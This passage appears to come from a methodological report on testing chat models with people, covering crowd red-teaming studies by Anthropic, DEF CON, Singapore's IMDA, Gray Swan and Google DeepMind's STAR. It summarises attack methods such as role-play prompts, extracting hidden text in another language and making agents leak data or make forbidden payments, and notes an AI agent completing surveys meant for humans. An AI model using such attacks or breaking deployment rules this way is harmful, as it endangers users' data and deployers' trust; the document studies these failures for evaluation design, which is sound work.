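| Television guide | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 2.8 |

The trip planner did better on the scripted prompts than with field testers, while the meal planner did much worse. All eight scripted meal prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one that asked for them "the more raw, the better". All five trip prompts were about the same weekend visit to Baltimore. A few questions about one meal or one city can easily miss an application's usual faults, or trigger an unusual one repeatedly.

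*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real requests. The first can't explain the gap in the table, because the table contains only annotators' ratings. The gap could also be due to chance, because the ratings came from few conversations. NIST had planned to learn from a large number of human interactions, but the published examples include the opinions of only 19 field testers. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

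The adversarial part of the pilot attracted more people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could join and that 457 did, while a similar exercise led by Singapore covered nine countries and languages. An evaluator could use a similar open invitation to collect ordinary conversations.

### When more people don't widen the test

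A second platform may bring in more of the same kinds of people. Xu and Malkin's participants on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk were mostly white, with similar numbers of men and women, and all were comfortable with paid computer tasks. The evaluator can recruit other people through organizations those people already use, such as clinics, libraries and interpreting services. A helper could sit with people who have never used a chatbot, without rewording their questions.

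If 1,000 people sign up but 30 of them write most of the conversations, the test mainly reflects those 30. The evaluator should use the platform's identifiers to enforce the cap on conversations per person, and publish the smallest number of people who together wrote half of the conversations.

Paid users also rarely need the answer. Someone planning an imaginary trip may not notice that the suggested train doesn't run on Sundays, and has no reason to argue about it. NIST began the instructions for each task by asking testers to suppose that they wanted something. It would be better to ask testers to bring a question they would have looked up anyway, or to use the assistant for a week whenever they need it. In its questionnaire, NIST also asked how likely testers were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip. An evaluator could use such answers to compare failure rates between people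 with real plans and people without them.

### Participants who use a chatbot

Some paid participants have a chatbot write their messages. To measure how often this happens, Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them with 712,930 tasks they had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model then checked whether chats held during a task had contributed to the answers. This method doesn't rely on confessions or detection software.

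ChatGPT had contributed to 1 percent of the submissions, and the rate didn't rise over the three years. Although 68 percent of the workers had used it on at least one task, 5 percent of them accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The study could have underestimated AI use, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services that it didn't cover. It could also have overestimated AI use, because it left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

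The rate may be higher for conversation tasks. The 1 percent is an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, and assistance was more common in tasks that took longer or paid more. Xu and Malkin's 8 percent on Prolific comes from a survey with several written answers, but that was only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 19 percent.

Even a modest share of such messages makes a test less varied. Xu and Malkin compared answers to one open question and found that suspected chatbot answers had a median length of 31 words, versus 12 for the others. They were also more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the rest, on a scale where 1 means identical. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, but only one of the other 153 participants did.

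The simplest remedy is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this with another 50 Prolific participants, the share suspected of using AI fell from 8 percent to zero, though a drop that small could be due to chance. The request also stops some AI agents that can fill in web pages by themselves. In tests in February 2026, Claude's agent refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers, while Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30 attempts. Gemini's refused with or without the request.

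The evaluator can also record when participants copy her text and paste in long passages from elsewhere. Blocking paste altogether worked badly on Mechanical Turk, where 29 percent of participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers and some appear to have disabled the blocking code.

Approval records do little to identify the heaviest AI users, because researchers had paid for 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining warning signs from many tasks for each worker. In their data, excluding the 5 percent of workers with the most assisted submissions would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. An evaluator can start with a short paid trial and invite back only people whose messages seem to be their own.

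### 100 people or 1,000?

Suppose an evaluator wants 5,000 conversations. She can ask 100 people for 50 each or 1,000 people for 5 each. She pays £9 an hour, as PRISM did. She expects each conversation to take 10 minutes and each person to need another 15 minutes for instructions and a questionnaire.

Conversations by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 50 from one person tell her less than 50 from different people. Survey statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two conversations by the same person are no more alike in whether they fail than any other two, and 1 if they always have the same result. With n conversations in total and m per person, the sample is worth about

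n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent conversations. The table assumes a fairly low ρ of 0.05, which she could check in a pilot.

| | 100 people, 50 each | 1,000 people, 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before platform fees | £7,725 | £9,750 |
| Time per person | 8.6 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Equivalent independent conversations | About 1,450 | About 4,170 |
| Margin of error for a 10% failure rate | ±1.5 points | ±0.9 points |
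| Chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the pool | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

The larger crowd costs 26 percent more and provides almost three times as much information. If she has only £7,725, she can pay 792 people for five conversations each, which provide about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten from the 1 percent group, so she would still need a quota to estimate the failure rate for that group.

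For a fixed budget, the most informative number of conversations per person is

m = √[(C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

where C is the cost of bringing in one person and c is the cost of one conversation. With the figures above, m is about 5. If she instead has to visit villages and spend five hours finding and training each participant, it rises to about 24.

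## Asking a crowd to make the model fail

The paid participants in the previous section tried to use a model normally. An evaluator can also recruit people to look for the model's faults and reward them for what they find. The insurer's security team needs such a test because strangers who want members' records won't behave like members. The staff doctor could use one too, since a crowd may describe chest pain in ways she wouldn't have thought to list.

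### Why attackers find what samples miss

As the dosing example showed, a random sample can easily miss a rare failure. An attacker can find one by following up on signs of weakness. If a model seems unsure about a painkiller dose for a ten-year-old, the attacker can ask about a younger child or a rarer drug.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost showed the value of such searches in *Beat the Machine* (2015), using classifiers, programs that sort items such as web pages into categories. A classifier usually gives a confidence score with each answer, and companies often have people check the cases with low scores. This finds many errors cheaply, but nobody checks a hateful page that the classifier rates as 98 percent likely to be harmless. Attenberg and colleagues asked people to find cases the classifier would get wrong, and paid them more when its confidence in the wrong answer was higher. The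 participants found more errors than the usual checks did, and many more high-confidence ones. Many of these errors fell into coherent groups of cases that the classifier had missed completely, which made them more useful to a developer than isolated oddities.

Anthropic's early experiments provide similar evidence for chat models. Its researchers found that showing a model 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made its output less toxic on a fixed set of test prompts. But when a crowd later attacked the model in live conversation, the samples made no discernible difference. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than the people.

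A chat model doesn't normally give a confidence score with its replies, so evaluators can't pay attackers by the formula in *Beat the Machine*. They usually pay for each conversation or offer prizes, and have a judge decide which attacks worked. The payment method and the choice of judge both affect what the crowd finds.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), Xu, Ju and colleagues collected the roughly 5,000 hostile conversations mentioned earlier and used them to make dialogue systems safer. The largest system their crowd attacked had 2.7 billion parameters. Anthropic used the same approach on a larger scale between November 2021 and June 2022, with models of up to 52 billion parameters.

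The study recruited 307 people through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, all in the United States. Their instructions were to "make the AI behave badly", with a few example topics, but they could choose their own. Participants first wrote a short description of their plan, then talked to the model for about four turns. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one to continue with. Afterward, they rated their attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The crowd cost at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.50 per attack.

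The researchers assigned people at random to one of 12 models without telling them which. There were four types, each in three sizes:

- a plain language model
- a model that had seen the 14 sample conversations
- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant rewarding it for replies that the scoring model rated highly

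Attackers considered about 35 percent of their attempts successful. The models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack, although the researchers thought this was partly because those models evaded questions.

The paper's best-known finding, that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, appears in the scoring model's ratings but not in the attackers' own ratings, which show no clear trend with size. Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to get good scores from that same scoring model, so its ratings are weak evidence that the larger ones were safer. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that good scores were to be expected.

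### What the crowd left out

About 50 people wrote roughly 80 percent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Some used templates, such as a request for insults in which they changed only the target and the first letter. Since Anthropic paid by the set on Mechanical Turk, a worker who reused a template earned more per hour than one who thought of something new. The comparison between models held up after the researchers adjusted for differences in skill between attackers, but the adjustment couldn't add topics that nobody had tried.

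Reviewers later labeled the topics of 1,000 conversations. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and nonviolent misconduct such as lying. Attacks involving nonviolent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Many conversations were labeled "Other", so the list of 20 topics didn't cover everything the crowd tried. The full dataset also contains less obvious ideas, including a small group of indirect attempts to get misinformation.

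The researchers observed no attacks involving computer code, although the models had learned from Python programs and could have helped with malicious software. A small group of Anthropic's staff had also found informally that an RLHF model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, but the crowd's attacks in the released data did not include this method. Some workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, but the researchers doubted their own ability to tell whether the answers would work.

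The instructions may explain part of the gap, since their wording about obnoxious and offensive things to say was unlikely to make people think of programming. Google DeepMind's later STAR project assigned topics to its attackers instead. The makeup of the crowd may also have mattered. Of the 115 people who answered a survey about themselves, none was under 25 and only two were 65 or older. Two-thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population.

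These gaps still matter because other developers reuse the data, which Alvarado Garcia and colleagues include among four widely used red-teaming datasets. A model that does well on it has been tested on thousands of requests for insults but no observed requests for malicious code.

### Public competitions

Public events can attract people who would not sign up for online piecework. The largest early one took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In two and a half days, 2,244 people held over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, from cybersecurity to human rights, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

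Participants easily got the models to state falsehoods. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that judges accepted 76 percent of the submissions that claimed a mathematical error, 61 percent of those about geography and 45 percent of those about law. Because participants chose what to submit, these percentages aren't the models' error rates in those subjects. The most successful methods, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority about a subject, resembled normal use. The organizers concluded that users might also unintentionally steer a model into telling them what they want to hear. An evaluator could test for this with ordinary conversations.

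Organizers of the 2024 event at DEF CON asked for fewer but better-documented findings. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 participants examined one open model, OLMo, and wrote 200 reports of behavior outside its stated purpose and scope. They received $7,400 of the $10,000 available. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) contrasts this approach with the previous year's search for one-off prompts that worked against several models.

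Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a different kind of challenge in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, looked for cultural stereotypes in four models. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online. Everyone tested in English and a regional language, and the organizers told them to write as ordinary users would instead of using technical tricks. The specialists, who worked in person, flagged 2,209 replies, of which reviewers accepted 1,335. Flattering questions, such as which Chinese city is richest or which South Korean province has the best-looking people, drew out stereotypes more readily than questions about the poorest or ugliest.

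The authority's next challenge tested for leaks of protected data instead of stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from simulated apps. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract the text from one app in English, but got it immediately with a simple question in Khmer. One person's results on one app can't establish a general difference between the languages, especially if the Khmer attempt came second.

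In 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a competition to attack AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions. Sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped bring the prizes to $171,800, the most for such an event at the time, according to Gray Swan. An automated judge assessed the attacks, and the institute helped calibrate the judge and ruled on appeals. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues report that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts made an agent break a rule, for example by disclosing data or making a forbidden payment.

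| Event | Participants | Target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | Eight models, 21 topics | Graphics card for winners |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | One model and its documentation | $7,400 for reports |
| Singapore 2024 | 54 in person, 308 online | Cultural stereotypes in four models | Points, with bonuses for breadth and variety |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 22 agents | $171,800 in prizes |
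| Singapore 2026 | More than 80 | Hidden data in simulated apps | Prizes for the top scorers |

### Prizes, time limits and audiences

In Singapore's first challenge, participants earned three points for an attack that took one prompt, two points if it took two, and one point if it took three. The organizers wanted single prompts that they could reuse in a benchmark, and 86 percent of the successful attacks took only one turn. That figure doesn't measure how quickly stereotypes appear in normal conversations, because the scoring rewarded participants for stopping after one message. With this scoring, the challenge also couldn't detect faults that emerge only at the tenth message.

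Bonus points in the same challenge discouraged the repetition seen at Anthropic. Teams earned five extra points for succeeding in four of the five categories of bias, and ten for every ten unique attacks. The results were fairly even across the four main categories, from 19 percent for stereotypes about wealth and class to 26 percent for gender, perhaps more because of the bonuses than because of the models.

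Time limits favor faults that people can find quickly. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants at DEF CON in 2023 had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes per task. A wrong sum is easy to provoke and check in that time. The English attack that took over an hour in Singapore would not have fit into a DEF CON session. Longer events let people build on partial successes, but they also favor those with free time.

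Testers' backgrounds affect which faults they think to look for. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with 26 people involved in red-teaming and observations of three public events. One interviewee, a community college student, had tested a model at DEF CON by asking about her small hometown in India, which a security professional from California would have had no reason to do. The model gave a general answer with nothing specific to the town.

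The interviewees disagreed about whom to recruit. One complained that companies rely on people without training in testing, whose results may have little validity. Another, an algorithm auditor, felt that experts like her were less representative of the people who would use the tools. Both concerns are valid, but they apply to different tests. Testing whether strangers can extract medical records requires skilled attackers, while testing whether a model insults people from a particular province requires people who know the insults.

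Judges can also narrow what the crowd contributes. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports that the organizers of the 2024 DEF CON event began requiring English on the second day because they had trouble grading other languages. That rule excluded many of the failures that Singapore's challenge was designed to find.

None of these events varied the prize, the time limit or the audience on its own, so they can't show how much each contributed. An evaluator could test the prize's effect by randomly assigning people to be paid either by the hour or per success, then comparing how many different types of failure each group finds.

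### Who decides that an attack worked

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and compared their ratings with the attacker's own. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the fact that people who guess will sometimes agree:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two people answering yes or no would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.32 means they agree 66 percent of the time.

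On the five-point scale, the attackers and reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers simply counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success, so some of the disagreement was about degree. Leaving out the attackers raised it to 0.55. The reviewers agreed with each other more than with the attackers, perhaps because the attackers knew what they had been trying to get the model to say. Anthropic had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. With this much disagreement, changing the judges can noticeably change the success rate.

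Singapore's first challenge had similar trouble. Reviewers accepted about 60 percent of the flagged replies both in person and online, but the rate varied significantly by country and language. Some cases were debatable. One participant objected when a model suggested cities in Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner, though many people in India look for a partner from their own region. IMDA also warns that some prompts forced a choice between two groups, and a model that picks whichever group is named first might look prejudiced. Asking again with the order reversed would show whether the model favored one group.

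The 2026 challenge largely avoided such disputes, because a participant either obtained the hidden text or didn't. Singh and colleagues, following earlier research, distinguish risks that people define alike, such as leaks of private information, from risks whose definition they dispute, such as unfairness. Planting a secret makes success clear, but participants get no credit for any other faults they notice. An evaluator who studies disputed harms can instead ask several people from the affected group to judge each reply, then publish how their judgments differed.

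### Prompts that beat one model

Evaluators often save successful attacks and use them as a fixed test for other models. This makes the original target look worse than it should. Suppose 1,000 prompts are tried on models A, B and C, and each model fails on 100 of them. Any two models share 40 failures, and all three share 25. The models are equally safe on these prompts, but their scores depend on which ones the evaluator keeps:

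| Prompts in the test | A fails | B fails | C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The 100 that beat A | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| The 160 that beat A or B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 34% |

The last row treats A and B equally but makes C look better than it is, because C played no part in the selection. A developer who collects attacks that work on its current models and then tests a new model on them will see a lower failure rate even if the new model is no better. Chance adds to the effect. If A's replies vary, some of the prompts made it fail only by luck, so A will fail on fewer than 100 when the evaluator tries them again.

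ANLI, the inference benchmark discussed in an earlier section, has this property by design. In its first round, people wrote questions to fool a particular version of BERT, and the test included only those that succeeded. That version therefore scored zero, and its score does not show how it compares with other models.

Anthropic's data has a milder form of the problem. It includes failed attacks, but 17,739 of the 38,961 conversations were with one model, the largest of those that had seen the 14 samples. Attackers could see that model's replies and adjust their next message to them, so the attacks aren't neutral between models even with the failures included.

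In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested how much having a model to beat changes what people write. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either normally or while trying to beat a model, then trained other models on each set. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied collection of ordinary ones, so the two methods had evidently produced different kinds of questions. The experiment measured the effects of training, so it supports the concern about rankings only indirectly.

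*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a platform on which people write examples to fool a current model. Developers replace that model as models improve, which keeps the test from becoming too easy. But scores from different rounds aren't comparable, because the crowd was trying to fool a different model each time. *Dynabench* suggests using several models as targets and combining the adversarial examples with naturally collected ones.

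The fairest comparison uses new attacks on every model. The evaluator assigns attackers at random, hides the models' names and gives each model the same number of attempts, as in a medical trial. Anthropic followed most of this procedure but did not give each model the same number of attempts. If the evaluator can collect only one set of prompts, she should save the failed attempts as well as the successful ones and run them all on every model. She can also compare two models using attacks developed against a third, provided that the third isn't much more closely related to one of them than to the other. IMDA did not treat its results as a direct comparison of the four models, because participants had tried different prompts on each.

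Saved attacks are still useful for finding faults. Zou and colleagues found that attacks on one agent often worked on others, so a developer should try them on its own model. But if the attacks succeed less often, the developer can't conclude that its model is safer than the one the attackers targeted.

### Why attack success is not a failure rate in use

The attack success rate for the same model depends on how hard people try. Suppose each reply to a certain kind of request has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A user who asks once and sees one reply has a 10 percent chance of seeing a harmful one. An attacker in Anthropic's interface who asks four times and sees two replies each time has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, chance of seeing at least one.

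The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the 2025 agent competition, about 3 percent of attempts succeeded. But when Zou and colleagues turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. The second result is more relevant to the insurer's security team, because someone who wants to steal data needs only one success.

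Attackers also choose situations that real users may rarely or never encounter. One interviewee told Singh and colleagues that it matters less that an image model draws only white female nurses if nobody asks it for pictures of nurses. Another compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, because a positive result probably means there is a problem, but a negative result is little evidence that there isn't one.

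The insurer can't calculate the product's failure rate from the attack success rate without knowing how often real attacks occur. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and 30 percent of attacks succeed, attackers cause a failure in three of every 100,000 conversations. The insurer would still have to add the failures that ordinary members encounter. The 30 percent applies only if real attackers are about as skilled and persistent as the test crowd, and real attackers may improve once the product is public.

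An evaluator should report how skilled the attackers were, how many attempts they made, how long they had, how many replies counted as one attempt and who judged the results. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a drop in the attack success rate from 30 to 20 percent reflects a safer model or a less determined crowd.

### Protecting the testers

A successful attack may expose the tester to a threat, a description of abuse or encouragement to commit suicide. Reviewers can find this harder than attackers do because they read conversations they didn't choose to start. Automated attackers can do some of the searching for failures, but people often still have to read the results.

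Before collecting attacks, Anthropic's researchers interviewed professionals who had managed the safety of workers exposed to harmful content. On their advice, the instructions warned people what they might see, told them to stay within their own limits and suggested breaks or less upsetting work between sessions. No topic was compulsory. Reviewers could skip a conversation after seeing a short preview. They could also ask questions and talk to each other in a chat channel shared with the researchers.

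The professionals recommended paying workers for their time because quotas add stress. Anthropic paid reviewers at least $20 an hour but paid most attackers by the set. Hourly pay would have given attackers less reason to hurry through upsetting material.

Reviewers seemed to cope well. In 49 survey responses from a group of 15, the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 were 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. Several said they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional, and Anthropic had picked these reviewers from workers it already knew better than others. Anyone who found the material distressing could have left or skipped the survey. An evaluator should also record how many people skip conversations or quit, and offer support to those who leave.

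Testers may also need legal protection. Singh and colleagues warn that people in the United States who test a model in good faith but without permission can lose their accounts or be sued. The insurer should get written permission from the model's developer before inviting anyone to attack its assistant, and tell participants exactly what it covers.

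## Choosing between open instructions and assigned topics

An organizer who recruits attackers has to decide whether to assign them topics. With open instructions, attackers can try anything, so they may find a fault the staff hadn't imagined. But people tend to return to what they know or what works quickly, as Anthropic's crowd did with its requests for insults. If the organizer assigns a topic to each conversation, she can spread the effort evenly, but only over the topics on her list. The insurer's security team could assign 200 conversations to stolen passwords and 200 to forged letters of authority, and learn nothing about a trick it forgot to include.

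Giving testers a list of topics doesn't spread their effort if they can choose from it. At DEF CON in 2023, contestants could work on any of 21 challenges. According to the organizers' figures in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, contestants held 2,350 conversations on the most popular challenge, which was to extract a hidden credit card number. They held 191 on the least popular, which was to show that a model answered similar questions about a minority and a majority group inconsistently. Demonstrating that inconsistency takes longer than showing that a model revealed the number. Only 2.4 percent of the conversations were on the challenge to elicit harmful behavior in another language that the model didn't show in English.

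### STAR's random assignments

At Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, left much less to the testers. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, averaging about 16 turns. For each conversation, software filled in a template with up to five parameters:

- the rule in the model's safety policy that the tester should get it to break
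- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which testers chose themselves before they started
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

A tester might have to act like a mildly pushy user looking for entertainment and get the model to repeat a stereotype about Asian women, but could choose the topic of the conversation, such as films. Testers who couldn't think of a topic could get random suggestions.

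The team paid the testers for their time, and they spent 1,614 hours on the attacks, or about 12 minutes per conversation. Judging the results took another 1,622 hours, which an organizer's budget also needs to cover.

The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for nonbinary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the team couldn't recruit enough of them as judges. All participants lived in the United States, and all attacks were in English.

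Random assignment also let Weidinger and colleagues study combinations of race and gender. The model wasn't significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender. But combinations of the two predicted its failures better than race and gender did separately, and it was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of color than about white men. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the pattern applied to only some groups of nonwhite women. If testers had chosen their own targets, some of these groups might have received too few attacks to compare.

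### Matching people to the group under attack

People may recognize an insult to their own group more easily than outsiders do, so in STAR, members of a group usually judged the attacks on that group. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged attacks in their fields. To measure the effect of group membership, Weidinger and colleagues also had outsiders judge some of the attacks on groups.

| Rule | Members who saw a violation | Outsiders who saw a violation |
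|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. For both rules together, the paper's tables list 45 percent for members and 38 or 39 percent for outsiders, but its text gives 30 percent for outsiders. Even 39 percent is puzzling because it is lower than the outsiders' rate for either rule alone. The separate figures for each rule are therefore safer to use.

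In a sample of the judges' comments, members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more often passed a reply because it included a disclaimer. The percentages don't show which group was right, and the groups mostly judged different conversations, since only 17 percent had judges from both. Still, an evaluator who uses only outsiders may report less hate speech than the people it targets would.

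Half the attacks on each group were supposed to come from its members, because they might know the stereotypes about it better. Matching attackers to groups this way had no clear effect on how often attacks succeeded. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for outsiders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members may still have tried stereotypes that outsiders didn't know, which the success rate doesn't measure.

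Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave their own rating and reasons. The team kept all three ratings instead of taking a majority vote. Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale similar to kappa. The explanations helped to trace this to disagreements about whether a story containing a stereotype promotes it, and whether a model breaks a rule if the user tricks it into doing so. An organizer can settle such questions in the rules before the next round.

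### What red teams missed and users reported

Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR's conversations with those from Anthropic's crowd, DEF CON in 2023, and real conversations from 2023 that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used embeddings to group similar ones into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named. The table gives the share of each source's conversations that fell into each cluster, calculated from the paper's counts.

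| Cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
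| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Advice and recommendations made up almost a third of the flagged conversations and hardly any of the red-teaming ones. People told to make a model behave badly probably won't ask it for everyday advice, such as which washing machine to buy. The gap in the second row is partly due to STAR's testers being unable to upload files.

The flagged conversations are also a selected sample, because users report what they notice and dislike. They may flag a refusal or a useless recommendation but miss a wrong dose that sounds plausible, and someone who has just received instructions for a crime has no reason to report it. The 30 percent shows that users were reporting a large class of problems that three big red-teaming efforts had barely touched, but it doesn't measure advice's share of all failures or of ordinary use.

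The same counts cast doubt on Weidinger and colleagues' broader claim that open instructions gave no wider coverage than assigned ones, and that STAR controlled where testers looked without making their conversations more clustered. STAR's conversations did concentrate on the intended subjects, but its three largest clusters held 56 percent of the conversations, compared with 52 percent for Anthropic and 43 percent for DEF CON. DEF CON is also a poor example of open instructions, because many of its contestants' conversations were about passwords and personal data, which is similar to what the credit card challenge required. The three projects also tested different models with different crowds in different years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

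### How wording changes the success rate

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined the wording of instructions more directly. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, how narrowly they named a subject, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Some were a single line and others more than 500 words. Two groups testing the same model for the same harm could therefore read almost entirely different instructions. Some published reports don't describe the instructions.

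For an experiment, the researchers took five sets of instructions that organizations had written for people, including Anthropic's from 2022. They used a language model to rewrite each set at three levels of detail for each of three kinds of harm: physical, psychological and harm to autonomy, which here included copyright violations. This produced 45 variants. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison.

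The testers were also language models. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, wrote 100 attacks for each variant, and an automated method refined them. The team tried the attacks on five open-weight models, which produced 20,812 scorable attempts. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was used to judge which attempts had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
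| Specificity | Broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| | Narrower kind | 16.1% |
| | One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Examples | With | 21.7% |
| | Without | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With | 15.1% |
| | Without | 18.7% |

The effect of specificity differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, narrower instructions led to fewer successes. For psychological harm, the success rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent at the middle level, then rose to 22.7 percent when the instructions named one specific harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm leads to requests that well-guarded models detect and refuse. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent with the broadest instructions to about 5 percent at the other two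 levels.

Of the four features, the researchers deliberately varied only specificity, so the results for length, examples and definitions are observational. Only two of the five original sets of instructions contained examples, and two contained definitions. Each comparison is therefore between two texts and three others that also differ in tone, purpose and rules, and collecting thousands of attempts doesn't solve this problem. When a stronger proprietary model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks, length and specificity still had clear effects. The effects of examples and definitions became statistically significant only when the researchers stopped adjusting for other differences between the five texts, which makes those results less convincing.

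Feffer and colleagues also conclude that the choice of harm matters almost as much as the choice of model. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. This conclusion applies only to the five open-weight models. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model, which resisted attacks much better, the multiplier for a change of model rose to about 5.7 by the same calculation.

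Human testers may respond differently to these instructions because, unlike a language model, they can get bored, skip the second page, or be asked about their hometowns. Success rate also doesn't measure breadth. A set of instructions that produced 100 versions of one effective attack would score higher than a set that produced 20 different failures and 80 refusals. Even the broadest of the 45 variants named a kind of harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether open instructions would turn up more surprises.

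Examples in the instructions may help testers succeed, but people who write test questions also tend to copy the examples they see. An organizer could give examples to testers with an assigned topic and leave them out when she wants new ideas. In either case, she should publish the instructions or at least describe them, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, because if testers report few harms of some kind, readers need to know whether anyone asked them to look for those harms.

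### How far a grid stretches

Suppose an organizer plans a test like STAR with 20 rules, 3 levels of intensity, 5 kinds of use and 24 groups of people. That makes 20 × 3 × 5 × 24 = 7,200 combinations, or cells. If she can collect 8,000 conversations, she has enough for about one per cell. Drawing cells at random would leave about a third of them empty, because others would be drawn more than once. She can fill every cell by shuffling the full list and working through it before repeating any.

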